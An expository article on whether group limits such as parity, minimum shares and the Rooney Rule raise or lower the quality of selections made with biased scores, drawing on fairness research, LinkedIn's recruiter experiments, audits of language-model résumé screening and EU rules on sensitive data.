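The alternative is to ask people which group they belong to. Self-reported data are usually the best available, but people can misreport, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring platform where only some users volunteer the information.

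Randomised response may make people more willing to answer. Each applicant privately spins a wheel that tells them to give their true group 80% of the time and the opposite answer 20% of the time. Nobody can be sure whether any one answer is true, but the employer knows how often answers are wrong. It can therefore get the 63% and 10% probabilities from the earlier example without guessing from anyone's name. Mehrotra and Vishnoi point out that this satisfies the two main assumptions of their method, that the probabilities are known and the errors are independent.

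A trusted third party could instead hold the true labels, run the selection and return only the list of names. The employer would never see an individual's record, though it might still infer something from the list.

An auditor who only needs totals can correct for wrong labels without identifying anyone. In the employer's pool, 38% of applicants carry the label B. If 80% of B's members and 20% of everyone else carry it, the real share is

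(0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30.

The correction works only if the error rates are the same among the people the auditor is counting, and they aren't if the employer has used the labels to choose its list. For the list with three people labelled B, the formula gives 1.7 members of B, but the true average is 2.6.

Search results raise a similar difficulty, because pages that match a query differ from pages in general. Jaenich and colleagues therefore run each query on a separate collection with known labels and estimate the error rates from the results. They tested the method on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles and 97 queries, with groups based on location, gender and the age of the topic. Their best version measured fairness more accurately than counting predicted labels. The advantage was statistically significant with several groups, but not with two.

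Averaging probabilities can improve estimates even without such a correction. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned every Florida voter to the most likely race, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2 points. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they underestimated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

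They also prove that, under certain assumptions, treating each person's most likely group as their actual group makes gaps between groups look smaller than they are. This could hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose an employer selects 8% of B and 12% of everyone else. The ratio is 67%, which fails the rule. With the labels from the example, the rates appear to be 9.5% and 11.6%, a ratio of 82%, which passes.

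Audits of totals can show a pattern over many selections, but they can't establish whether one list of ten meets its bounds. They may also omit small groups defined by more than one attribute. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), for example, leaves out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data.

### The European rules on sensitive data

European data protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers, the companies that develop AI systems, if their systems were "high-risk", a category that includes software for screening job applicants. They could use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. A provider may use the data only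 as far as strictly necessary, and only if it meets six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and up-to-date measures such as pseudonymisation protect them;
- only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
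- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

The same permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers), and both providers and deployers of other AI systems, so an employer that has bought a screening program can rely on this permission. The wider permission does not require them to look for bias.

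Before the change, the EU's two data protection bodies asked for a clearly defined scope, strict necessity and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment "weakens or complicates" the safeguards for sensitive data.

Article 4a is better suited to testing a program for bias than to enforcing group limits. An employer can collect ethnicity data, check whether its program underrates one group, have the program corrected and delete the data. To enforce a minimum for each ethnic group, the employer would need new data for every list, and Article 4a does not define "correction" clearly enough to settle whether this qualifies. The ban on access by other parties also appears to rule out passing the data to a trusted third party. Limits on the numbers of women and men avoid this obstacle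 because sex is not a specially protected category, but the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

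## Do group limits lower or raise the quality of the selection?

A limit can't raise the total score of the people the software selects, because it only rules out some selections. If it rules out the highest-scoring one, the total is lower. But the employer wants good interviewees, and a score is only an estimate of how good someone is. If the scores are systematically wrong for some groups, a selection with a lower total score can contain better candidates.

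### What each rule costs in the interview pool

The table compares the rules when the scores are accurate (third column) and when every score in B and C is 10% below the applicant's true quality (fourth column). In the second case, a member of B or C who scored 81 has a true quality of 90. The last column shows how large the understatement must be before a rule improves on selection by score alone.

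| Rule | Best selection | Total score | Total true quality if B's and C's scores are 10% too low | Understatement above which the rule raises quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8/2/0 | 893 | 912.4 | – |
| At least one from each group | 8/1/1 | 892 | 911.3 | None |
| Parity within ten points | 7/2/1 | 891 | 919.7 | 2.4% |
| Exact parity | 6/3/1 | 887 | 924.8 | 3.5% |
| At least two from each group | 6/2/2 | 884 | 921.4 | 5.3% |
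| No group above half | 5/4/1 | 879 | 925.7 | 5.4% |
| Shares of the people served | 5/3/2 | 878 | 924.6 | 5.8% |
| Equal representation | 4/3/3 | 859 | 913.3 | 9.8% |

If the scores are accurate, parity lowers the total score by six points, or 0.7%, and even equal representation lowers it by less than 4%. The loss is small because the applicants near the cut-off have similar scores. When their scores differ more, the loss can be much larger. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, limits lowered the total score by up to about a third.

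If the scores in B and C are 10% too low, the ten best applicants are actually five from A, four from B and one from C, with a total of 925.7 points. Selecting by score alone falls about 13 points short of that total, and selecting with parity falls less than one point short.

Requiring one person from each group makes the selection slightly worse in this case, because it moves a place from B to C even though the scores understate both groups equally. If only C's scores were too low, the same rule would raise quality once the understatement exceeded 1.2%. A limit helps only if it moves places to people whom the scores underrate.

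### When does the Rooney Rule pay?

An employer usually has to adopt a rule before it sees the applicants, so it needs to know whether the rule helps on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, answer this for the original Rooney Rule, with one reserved place. Their model works as follows:

1. There are α minority applicants for every majority applicant, with α at most 1.
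2. Everyone's true quality comes from the same power law, in which the chance of a quality of at least t is t^−(1+δ), for t ≥ 1. A few people are then far better than the rest, as with scientists' citations or musicians' sales. If δ = 1, one person in four has a quality of at least 2, and one in a hundred at least 10.
3. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides the quality of every minority applicant by a bias factor β, which is greater than 1.
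4. It picks the k applicants with the highest ratings. If they all belong to the majority, the Rooney Rule replaces the lowest-rated one with the highest-rated minority applicant.

The rule changes something only when the committee has rated every minority applicant below its last choice. That is some evidence against the newcomer, but the bias makes it weaker evidence than the committee thinks. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that with two places and many applicants, the rule raises expected quality exactly when φ₂ > 1. In slightly rearranged form,

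φ₂ = (α^(1−s) / s) × [(1 + c)^(1+s) − c^(1+s) − (1 + s)·c^s],

where s = δ/(1+δ) and c = α·β^−(1+δ). The number c is roughly the odds that the committee's top-rated applicant comes from the minority. Without bias these odds would be α, and they fall as β grows. For any given α and δ, φ₂ rises with β, so if the rule helps at one level of bias, it also helps at every higher level.

With δ = 1, the formula gives these thresholds:

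| Minority applicants per majority applicant (α) | Bias factor above which the rule raises quality | Share of true quality that the committee sees at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 8.9 | 11% |
| 0.25 or less | None is large enough | – |

These biases are very strong, far above the 3.5% at which parity raises the quality of the selection in the interview pool. Under a power law, the best applicants differ widely in quality, and with only two places, the reserved one displaces the majority applicant the committee ranks second in that group.

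The extreme case, in which a committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant, explains the figure of 0.25. With δ = 1, the second-best person in a large group is on average half as good as the best, and so is the best person in a group a quarter of the size. The reserved place therefore improves the selection only if the minority is more than a quarter as large as the majority. With ten places, the reserved place displaces only the tenth-best majority applicant, so in a very large pool about 3.4 minority applicants for every hundred from the majority would be enough. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, for short lists in large pools, that if the rule helps with k places, it helps with k + 1.

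A rule can raise the average quality of the selection and still lower it in most of the cases where it changes the list. With the same extreme committee, two places and α = 0.3, the replacement is worse than the person displaced in 59% of those cases. The average rises because a few replacements are much better than the people they displace.

The answer also depends on the shape of the distribution, which few employers know. With α = 0.3 and a bias factor of 10, the rule raises quality if δ = 1 but lowers it if δ is 0.5 or 3. When δ is very small, applicants differ so much in quality that even a strong bias rarely changes their order. When δ is large, a small minority is unlikely to include anyone as good as the second-best majority applicant. If quality instead has a fixed maximum, as exam marks do, the rule raises quality under much weaker conditions. With two places and two groups of equal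 size, it raises expected quality whenever there are enough applicants, as long as the committee never rates minority applicants close to the maximum. In a huge pool, the best people in both groups are close to the maximum, so even a small bias keeps out nearly everyone from the minority.

An employer could try to estimate the bias from its record. If it has made m hires, N of them from the minority, and α was the same each time, the most likely bias factor is

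β = ((m/N − 1)·α)^(1/(1+δ)).

Suppose a third of the applicants belong to the minority, so α = 0.5, but only three of 30 hires do. The estimate is 2.1 if δ = 1 and 1.5 if δ = 3. The formula attributes the whole shortfall to bias because it assumes the groups are equally good. If the minority applicants had been weaker, the employer would find a bias that didn't exist.

Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025) simulated a less extreme bias in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*. An employer could select up to 20 of 60 candidates, who were split equally between two groups, and had to pay for every interview. Interviews showed one group's candidates at only 70% of their true quality. Requiring the employer to select, on average, equal numbers from both groups lowered the value it saw, after interview costs, by less than 6%. Measured by true quality instead, such limits could make the search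 more efficient than no limits.

When the bias was much stronger, parity sometimes led the employer to leave places empty. Few candidates from the underrated group seemed worth selecting, and the employer could equalise the numbers by taking fewer people from the other group instead. A well-chosen minimum share for the underrated group avoided this.

### Scores that are less precise for one group

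Scores can lead to poor selections even if they are right on average for every group. An employer may know the schools that group A attended but not those that group B attended. Its ratings of group B then have larger errors than its ratings of group A, though they are too high as often as too low. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models this problem by assuming that true quality follows the same normal distribution in both groups, and that each score is the true quality plus a random error, which tends to be larger in one group.

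If there are places for fewer than half the applicants, selecting by score takes too many people from the group whose scores have larger errors. Very high scores usually involve some luck, and luck plays a bigger part in that group. Suppose true quality averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 in one group and 10 in the other. Someone with a score of 90 then has an expected true quality of 84 in the first group but 75 in the second.

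Parity reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. To select the top tenth of each group, the employer sets the pass mark at about 74 for the group with precise scores and 78 for the other. The last person selected from the precise group has an expected quality of about 71, compared with 69 in the other group, so the best selection would take even fewer people from the group with the larger errors. Emelianov and colleagues prove that expected quality rises steadily as the selection moves towards this optimum. In their model, parity therefore gives higher expected quality than selection by score, except when exactly half the pool gets a place and the two are equivalent. The four-fifths rule never does worse than selection by score, but it gains less than parity.

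The group that gains places from parity need not be a disadvantaged one. If the employer has less experience of judging a minority, and so makes larger errors about its members, selection by score alone gives that minority too many places and parity takes some away. The scores may also be too low for the same minority, which reduces its places. The minority could then end up slightly below parity when the best selection would include even fewer of its members, so raising it to parity would lower quality.

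Emelianov and colleagues also tested cases that break their assumptions. With simulated candidates whose quality followed a power law, parity raised average quality by up to 40% and never lowered it by more than 0.1%. They then took the results of 384,977 people who sat an Indian university entrance exam in 2009, treated the marks as true quality, and added random errors. When the errors were much larger for women than for men, parity raised the quality of a small selection by up to about 30%. When the errors were similar for both, it lowered quality by about 2%, because more men than women had very high marks.

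After choosing an interview list, the employer learns more at the interviews and then hires the best people. Parity on the list still raises the quality of those hired if the list is not much longer than the number of jobs, or if it includes more than half the pool. In an example with jobs for a tenth of the pool, parity helped on lists of up to about a fifth of the pool. In tests on lists of intermediate length, parity never lowered quality by more than 2%. But parity on a longer list sometimes made hiring rates less equal than they were with no limits.

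### People in more than one underrated group

Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) show in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* that separate limits on sex and ethnicity can lower the quality of the selection and leave out some combinations of sex and ethnicity.

Suppose women's scores are 20% too low, Black applicants' scores are 20% too low, and the two errors multiply for Black women. Among four applicants with a true quality of 100, the white man then scores 100, the white woman and the Black man score 80 each, and the Black woman scores 64. The employer wants half the places to go to women and half to Black applicants. The white man and the Black woman together meet these limits, as do the white woman and the Black man. The first pair has a total score of 164 and the second 160, so the software selects the first, and would still do so if the second pair were slightly better.

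If the errors compounded more strongly and the Black woman scored only 55, the software would select the second pair. So with separate limits, the software can select too many or too few Black women, depending on how the biases combine, and the limits can't correct either mistake.

Mehrotra and colleagues prove that, under general conditions on the distribution of quality, setting a separate minimum for each group cannot recover all the quality lost to bias. In one family of cases, even the best separate minimums reach only eight ninths of the quality of an unbiased selection. Setting a minimum for every combination of groups, roughly in proportion to its share of the pool, recovers almost all the lost quality. The employer can set these minimums without knowing the size of the biases or the distribution of quality. Everyone with the same combination faces the same bias, so the scores rank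 them correctly among themselves, and if all combinations are equally good, the best people are spread across the combinations roughly in proportion to the number of people in each.

This works only if the list has enough places for every combination to get roughly its share, and a list of ten is too short.

### Several judges with the same bias

An employer can't cancel out bias by using a panel of judges if all of them underrate the same group. In *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias*, Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023) study panels whose members each rank all the candidates. They prove that with the right group limit and enough rankings, the selection is nearly as good as one based on unbiased rankings.

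The number of rankings needed depends on how the panel combines them. The Borda count gives each candidate points based on their position in every ranking, and the number needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of candidates, whereas it grows exponentially under a rule that counts only first choices. A limit reserves places for the underrated group, but the panel still has to decide who should fill them. If hardly any judge ranks a member of that group first, the first choices give almost no information about which members are best.

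These results assume that the unbiased rankings are independent draws from one distribution and that the bias follows certain rules. Boehmer and colleagues show that without such assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee even a small fraction of the best quality, with or without limits. They also describe related work on recommending items with several attributes, where the pattern of quality can differ between attributes. In that case, no limit fixed in advance is good enough, and the software has to calculate a suitable one from the data.

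### Does the rule reduce the bias itself?

A committee that has to interview people it underrates may discover its mistake. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) models a panel that makes a new shortlist in every round, sees how good the selected people really are, and adjusts its view of the minority. Under the Rooney Rule, the panel's bias falls at a rate of roughly 1/k, where k is the length of the shortlist. Without the rule, the rate is roughly 1/n, where n is the number of candidates, because the panel seldom selects the minority candidates who could prove it wrong. With ten places and 100 applicants, the panel therefore learns about ten times as fast under the rule.

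Part of this conclusion follows from the model's assumption that minority candidates are never worse than the panel expects. Under that assumption, every piece of evidence reduces the bias. In reality, a weak candidate who gets a reserved place could confirm a stereotype. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention this concern among the arguments against the rule.

Celis and colleagues also ran an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants repeatedly chose from tiles of two colours, one of which was shown with values that were too low. After each round they learned the true values of the tiles they had chosen. Participants who had to follow the Rooney Rule chose more tiles of the underrated colour than the rule required, and more than participants without the rule did. The quality of their choices was not much lower. This shows that people can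 learn from forced choices when the feedback is quick and exact. But the participants had no lifelong stereotypes about the tiles, and employers rarely get such clear feedback.

### Limits compared with corrected scores

Instead of setting limits, an employer could correct the scores, which can lead to the same selection. For example, adding five points to every score in B and C would produce the same 6/3/1 selection as parity. Aminian and colleagues prove that the best way to select equal numbers from two groups on average is to raise every candidate's value in one group and lower every value in the other by the same amount, with some random tie-breaking. The employer chooses the number of points when it corrects scores and the mix of groups when it sets a limit, and the candidates' scores determine the other.

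Correcting the scores is better than parity if the employer knows the size of the error. If it knows that the scores in B and C are 10% too low, it can divide them by 0.9 and find the best selection, 5/4/1, which is worth almost one point more than parity's 6/3/1. But if it makes the same correction when the scores are only 5% too low, its selection is worth 901.1, less than the 902.2 it would have had without any correction. Parity gives 904.9, the best possible result. In this pool, 6/3/1 is the best selection for any understatement between 4.7% and 9.1%, so an employer who knows only that the error is in that range can safely use parity.

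*Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025) proves that, in its model, reducing the bias directly never lowers the disadvantaged group's selection rate relative to the other group's.

Neither method corrects errors within a group. If a test underrates only the members of C who went to poor schools, a place reserved for C still goes to C's highest scorer, who may not be the group's best applicant.

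The case for proportional limits also depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are equally good, which Kleinberg and Raghavan, Emelianov and colleagues, and Mehrotra and colleagues all make in their main results. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend it by arguing that in many settings real differences seem small compared with the effects of bias. If the assumption is true, a proportional selection from a large pool is close to the best one. But if the scores in the interview pool are accurate, the six points lost to parity are a real loss. The employer can't tell which is the case from the scores alone, and would need to know how people with the same score from different groups later performed.

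### Why an ideal selector can only lose

Suppose an employer makes the best use of everything it knows, including each group's typical quality and the size of the bias and errors in its scores, to work out each applicant's expected true quality. It then selects the ten highest. No other ten applicants have a higher expected total, so a limit can only lower that total or leave it unchanged.

So far, then, limits have raised quality only in comparison with a selector who makes a mistake. Anyone who argues that limits raise quality has to identify that mistake and explain why the selector won't correct it directly. For unconscious bias, a plausible explanation is that people can't easily correct a bias they don't notice. This explanation is less convincing for software, because its owner can test the scores against later performance, at least for the people hired, and adjust them.

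The argument also takes the applicants' quality as fixed, but people may work harder if they think they have a chance. In the model in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022), candidates choose how much effort to put into improving their quality. Improving is harder for some groups than others, for example because poorer families struggle to pay for preparatory courses. When a place is very valuable, the group that finds it harder makes less effort and gets less than its share of the places, even if the selector uses all its information perfectly.

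Parity makes the two groups' efforts more equal. In most cases the under-represented group tries harder, because its members now compete with one another for a guaranteed share of the places, and the other group tries less hard. Selection quality can then rise even though the selector was making no mistake. It can also fall, and the paper gives an upper limit for the loss. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) also finds that candidates' strategic behaviour matters most when places are scarce. In contests that select one candidate in ten, as in the interview pool, this behaviour widens the gaps between groups.

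## What happened when group limits were used in practice?

The models in the last section depend on assumptions about how biased the scores are and what the selector does with the list. LinkedIn, a networking site where companies recruit, has tested group limits on real users.

### LinkedIn's recruiter search

Recruiters use a product called LinkedIn Recruiter to search the site's members and send them messages. Software scores the members who match a search by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire, and lists them in that order. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn added limits that keep the gender balance of the list close to that of everyone who matches the search. If a group makes up a fraction p of those members, its number among the first j results must lie between jp rounded down and jp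 rounded up, for every j. The software fills the list from the top:

1. If any group would fall below its minimum at the next position, the software takes the highest scorer from the groups in that situation.
2. Otherwise, it takes the highest scorer from the groups that are still below their maximum.

Applied to the employer's 100 applicants, the rule lists ten people, whose groups are, in order, A, A, B, A, B, A, A, C, A, B. These are the same ten people as under exact parity, but an employer who stopped reading after seven names would see nobody from group C.

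The rule checks only one position ahead. With four or more groups, two may need the same position to reach their minimums, and the software can then give it to only one. This did not matter at LinkedIn, which balanced only gender.

LinkedIn treats everyone who matches a recruiter's search as qualified, so its limits are a form of equal opportunity. The limits do not correct for the search criteria. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience and few women have it, a list representative of the matching candidates will contain few women.

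For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn ran a test with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing the rebalanced lists to a random half and lists in order of score to the rest. The share of searches in which both sexes met their minimums at every position rose from 33% to over 95%. Among the first 100 results, the sex with the larger shortfall had on average about 77% of its proportional share without the limits and 99% with them. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that received a positive reply each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the limits to all recruiters worldwide.

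LinkedIn assigned recruiters at random, so the test is good evidence that the limits did not discourage them. The jump in representative results is less informative because the software was enforcing representation. Geyik and colleagues report total messages, without separate figures for women and men, and they did not measure hires. The test therefore can't show whether more women heard from recruiters or got jobs.

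LinkedIn applied the limits as the last step before display, because earlier steps remove some people, such as those who already work for the recruiter's company, and this would upset a balance set beforehand. Applying the limits to the finished list also let engineers change the scoring model without redesigning the limits.

The open-source toolkit AIF360 now includes a more cautious version of the method, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025). When no minimum is at risk, this version takes the next person from the group whose minimum will rise soonest, even if someone from another group has a higher score. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) note in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* that LinkedIn's own analyses did not establish whether having more women in the search results led to more women being contacted or interviewed.

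### Does a balanced shortlist change who is chosen?

Experiments can also test how people choose from the list. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, asked more than 4,900 people on Mechanical Turk to recommend four of eight fictional candidates to a friend. The researchers wrote profiles of similar strength for 14 occupations and randomly gave them women's and men's names. In the main comparison, 25%, 50% or 75% of the names on a list were women's.

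When half the candidates were women, the researchers found no bias in ten of the 14 occupations. For example, only 5% of American orthopaedic surgeons are women, but women received 47% of the recommendations, close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. Participants did favour women as nannies and as obstetricians and gynaecologists. This preference came mainly from female participants, and changing the balance of the list did not remove it. In some other occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out, so the overall figures looked unbiased.

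The experiment shows that a skewed list can produce skewed choices even when the people choosing have no preference. But its participants chose among equally strong candidates for an imaginary vacancy, while a real employer applying group limits will often be comparing people with different scores. The employer may also have too few candidates from one group to make a balanced list. Only 3.5% of plumbers, for example, are women.

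Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested LinkedIn's rule on a simulated hiring site with 1,079 participants from Mechanical Turk. They took three sets of ten real workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs. Each set had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the lower half of TaskRabbit's ranking. Participants chose four people for each of three jobs. They saw the workers in TaskRabbit's order, in random order, or in an order that aimed for 42% women at every position. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

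| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Order with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | First choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving assistance | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

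The limits mainly affected who was chosen first, and had much less effect on the four choices together. Random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came simply from moving women up from the bottom of the list. The same three women were available in every order, so the experiment did not test another effect of group limits, which is adding applicants to a list of ten when they would otherwise have had no chance.

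The effect of the limits depended on the job and the workers' records. Participants were less likely to choose women for moving than for event staffing, after adjusting for differences in records and position. In one set, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and the limits raised their share of all four choices for the moving job only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another, the women had records much like the men's but held the last three positions, and their share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the third set, the women had good records and already received over 40% of the choices for every job, so the limits could do little to raise their share over four choices. Sühr and colleagues describe these comparisons between sets as exploratory.

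Some participants had their own ideas of fairness. They knowingly favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another, or picked from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced workers a chance. Participants also spent a few minutes on a task that paid under a dollar, and real employers have more at stake.

### Why interviews can undo the balance without bias

Suppose the employer interviews four people from A, three from B and three from C, and hires two. If the interviewer ranks them in the same order as the software's scores, the jobs go to the applicants who scored 95 and 93. Both are from A and would have been hired without limits. If the interviewer's judgement is unrelated to the scores, all ten have the same chance, and B and C together get 60% of the jobs on average.

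Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that, in general, the more closely the software's scores agree with the manager's judgement, the less an equal shortlist changes who gets hired. This is because the software has to accept lower-scoring women to fill half the list when most applicants are men. A manager with similar criteria will also rate those women lower on average, even without any bias against women.

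A simulation of equal shortlists used records of 799,000 applicants to eight US technology companies. It covered jobs for which most applicants were men. A typical vacancy attracted 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the first screening and about seven passed the first interview. Screening scores and managers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.43, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

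| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the equal shortlist | Women after the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |

About half of the gain on the shortlist remained after the interview. The simulation assumes that managers are unbiased, but an observer who saw only the fall from 50% to 41% might blame it on their bias.

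These outcomes are simulated, and no company changed its shortlists for the study. Parasurama and Ipeirotis also had to infer managers' ratings from résumés and past decisions. Given one applicant who passed the interview and one who didn't, their model ranked the one who passed higher only 68% of the time. They also assume that managers would not change their behaviour in response to the limits, but a manager who knows that a rule put someone on the list might judge that person more harshly.

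In a further simulation with the same data, limits in proportion to the applicant pool did not help women. Women were already shortlisted at higher rates than men, so these limits reduced their places on the shortlist. Women did best when the shortlist had equal numbers of women and men whom the manager was likely to rate about equally. This lowered quality only slightly in the simulation, but the researchers had to generate the candidates' true quality artificially.

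Balancing a list does least when the scores used to rank it agree with recruiters' judgement, which may limit what LinkedIn's rule can achieve. Parasurama and Ipeirotis point out that LinkedIn trains its scores on recruiters' decisions because it can't see how people perform in their jobs, so its scores are likely to agree with recruiters' judgement.

Sports teams and political parties have applied group limits without software. The evidence on the NFL's Rooney Rule is mixed. In 2011 Benjamin Solow, John Solow and Todd Walker found no sign that it had helped minority coaches become head coaches. In 2015 Cynthia DuBois compared the league with other coaching jobs and estimated that the rule had made a minority candidate about a fifth more likely to fill a vacancy. The league has only 32 teams, so neither estimate can be very precise. Sweden offers better evidence. In 1993 its Social Democratic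 Party required local candidate lists to alternate between women and men. In a 2017 paper, Timothy Besley, Olle Folke, Torsten Persson and Johanna Rickne studied 290 municipalities over ten elections and judged politicians' competence by comparing their earnings with those of similar people. The competence of the party's male politicians rose most where the rule brought in the most women. The researchers attribute this largely to the resignation of mediocre male leaders. Earnings are an imperfect measure of political skill, but the study covers real parties in which the rule changed who held office.

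### Language models that screen applicants

Employers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read job applications. Researchers audit these models with résumés from invented applicants, changing the name or another sign of group membership while keeping the qualifications the same.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white. The models decided whether to offer each applicant a telephone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of applicants with Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

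In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between two equally qualified candidates. This is closer to a real selection than a yes-or-no test, which has no fixed number of places. If a model treated groups equally, each group would win about half its comparisons. White men generally won least often, though the differences varied by job, and GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally.

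Other audits examine the shortlist itself. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) measures how often a résumé drops out of the top n when its demographic details change. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) removes names but leaves cultural hints, then counts how often candidates from each group get the top score, which would put them on the shortlist. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), models choose ten academic references from pools of 20 to 48, a task much like choosing ten interviewees. The models showed no detectable gender gap when women and men had written equal numbers of the references in the pool. In unequal pools, some models showed a bias, and its strength depended on the pool's make-up. A model that passes a test on a balanced pool may therefore still be biased with an employer's actual applicants.

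Which groups the bias favors depends on the test as well as the model. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) finds advantages for women, Black applicants and people with degrees. It also lists earlier audits that found disadvantages for Black-associated names in résumé retrieval and for Black men in résumé scoring.

This is a problem for one-sided limits. Suppose an employer sets a minimum for women because its model favours men, then switches to a newer model that favours women. The minimum no longer has any effect, and nothing limits the new bias. A minimum and a maximum for each group would restrict errors in both directions. Gao and colleagues and Castleman and colleagues found biases that group limits might have to correct, but neither team imposed limits on the models, so their results don't show how well limits would work.

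Castleman and colleagues also gave models pairs of résumés that differed by one relevant qualification, and the models picked the stronger one between 44% and 93% of the time. In most of the errors, the model declined to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. If a model can barely distinguish two candidates, replacing one with the other to meet a group limit may lower true quality only slightly, even if their scores differ. These figures come mostly from résumés that other language models wrote, and average accuracy was nine points lower on real ones.

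A human reviewer may not correct a model's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose equally across racial groups when they worked alone but followed a biased program's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### How to audit a finished selection

An auditor who has the list and each applicant's group can start by counting, without a statistical test. If the employer promised to stay within ten points of parity, group A may have at most seven places, so an 8/2/0 selection exceeds that limit by one.

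If the list is ranked, the auditor should also check its top positions, because recruiters pay most attention to the first names (*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, 2026).

*FINS Auditing Framework* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2022) proposes measures that compare groups on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One divides the lowest selection rate by the highest, and another divides the smallest group's share of the places by the largest group's share.

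| Selection | Violation of parity within ten points | Lowest selection rate ÷ highest | Smallest share of places ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/2/0 | 1 place | 0 | 0 |
| 7/2/1 | None | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 6/3/1 | None | 1 | 0.17 |
| 4/3/3 | 2 places | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The last two columns favour different selections because one compares the list with the pool and the other measures how close the groups are to equal numbers. The auditor has to choose the measure that matches the employer's aim. Either measure can also be applied to part of the pool. For example, the ratio of selection rates tests for equal opportunity if the auditor counts only qualified applicants. For a short list, a ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, is not enough to establish disparate impact, although Cachel and Rundensteiner write that a ratio below 0.8 means it is present.

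To allow for chance, the auditor can ask how often a random draw would produce a result at least as lopsided. Peng and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If m of N applicants belong to a group and the employer draws k names at random, the probability of getting exactly x from the group is

P(x) = C(m, x) · C(N − m, k − x) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. In the interview pool, a random draw of ten would include nobody from C 33% of the time, and eight or more people from A 15% of the time. One 8/2/0 list is therefore weak evidence of bias. But if the employer drew up three such lists from separate pools of the same make-up, and none included anyone from C, chance would explain that only 3.6% of the time.

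A random draw treats all applicants as equally suitable. If they aren't, the auditor should compare people with similar qualifications, provided the measure of qualifications is fair.

In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, women received 60% of all recommendations for obstetricians and gynaecologists and 59% of the first choices. The researchers report that the bias disappeared in the first choices, because that result was no longer statistically significant. But the lack of significance doesn't prove that there was no bias. The percentage hardly changed, and the test used only 100 first choices, compared with 400 recommendations, so it was less able to detect a bias of the same size.

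Testing many groups raises the risk of finding bias where there is none. If an auditor runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level and there is no bias, at least one will look significant about half the time. Gao and colleagues therefore also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Two of the smaller racial gaps, in models from Google and xAI, were no longer significant after this correction.

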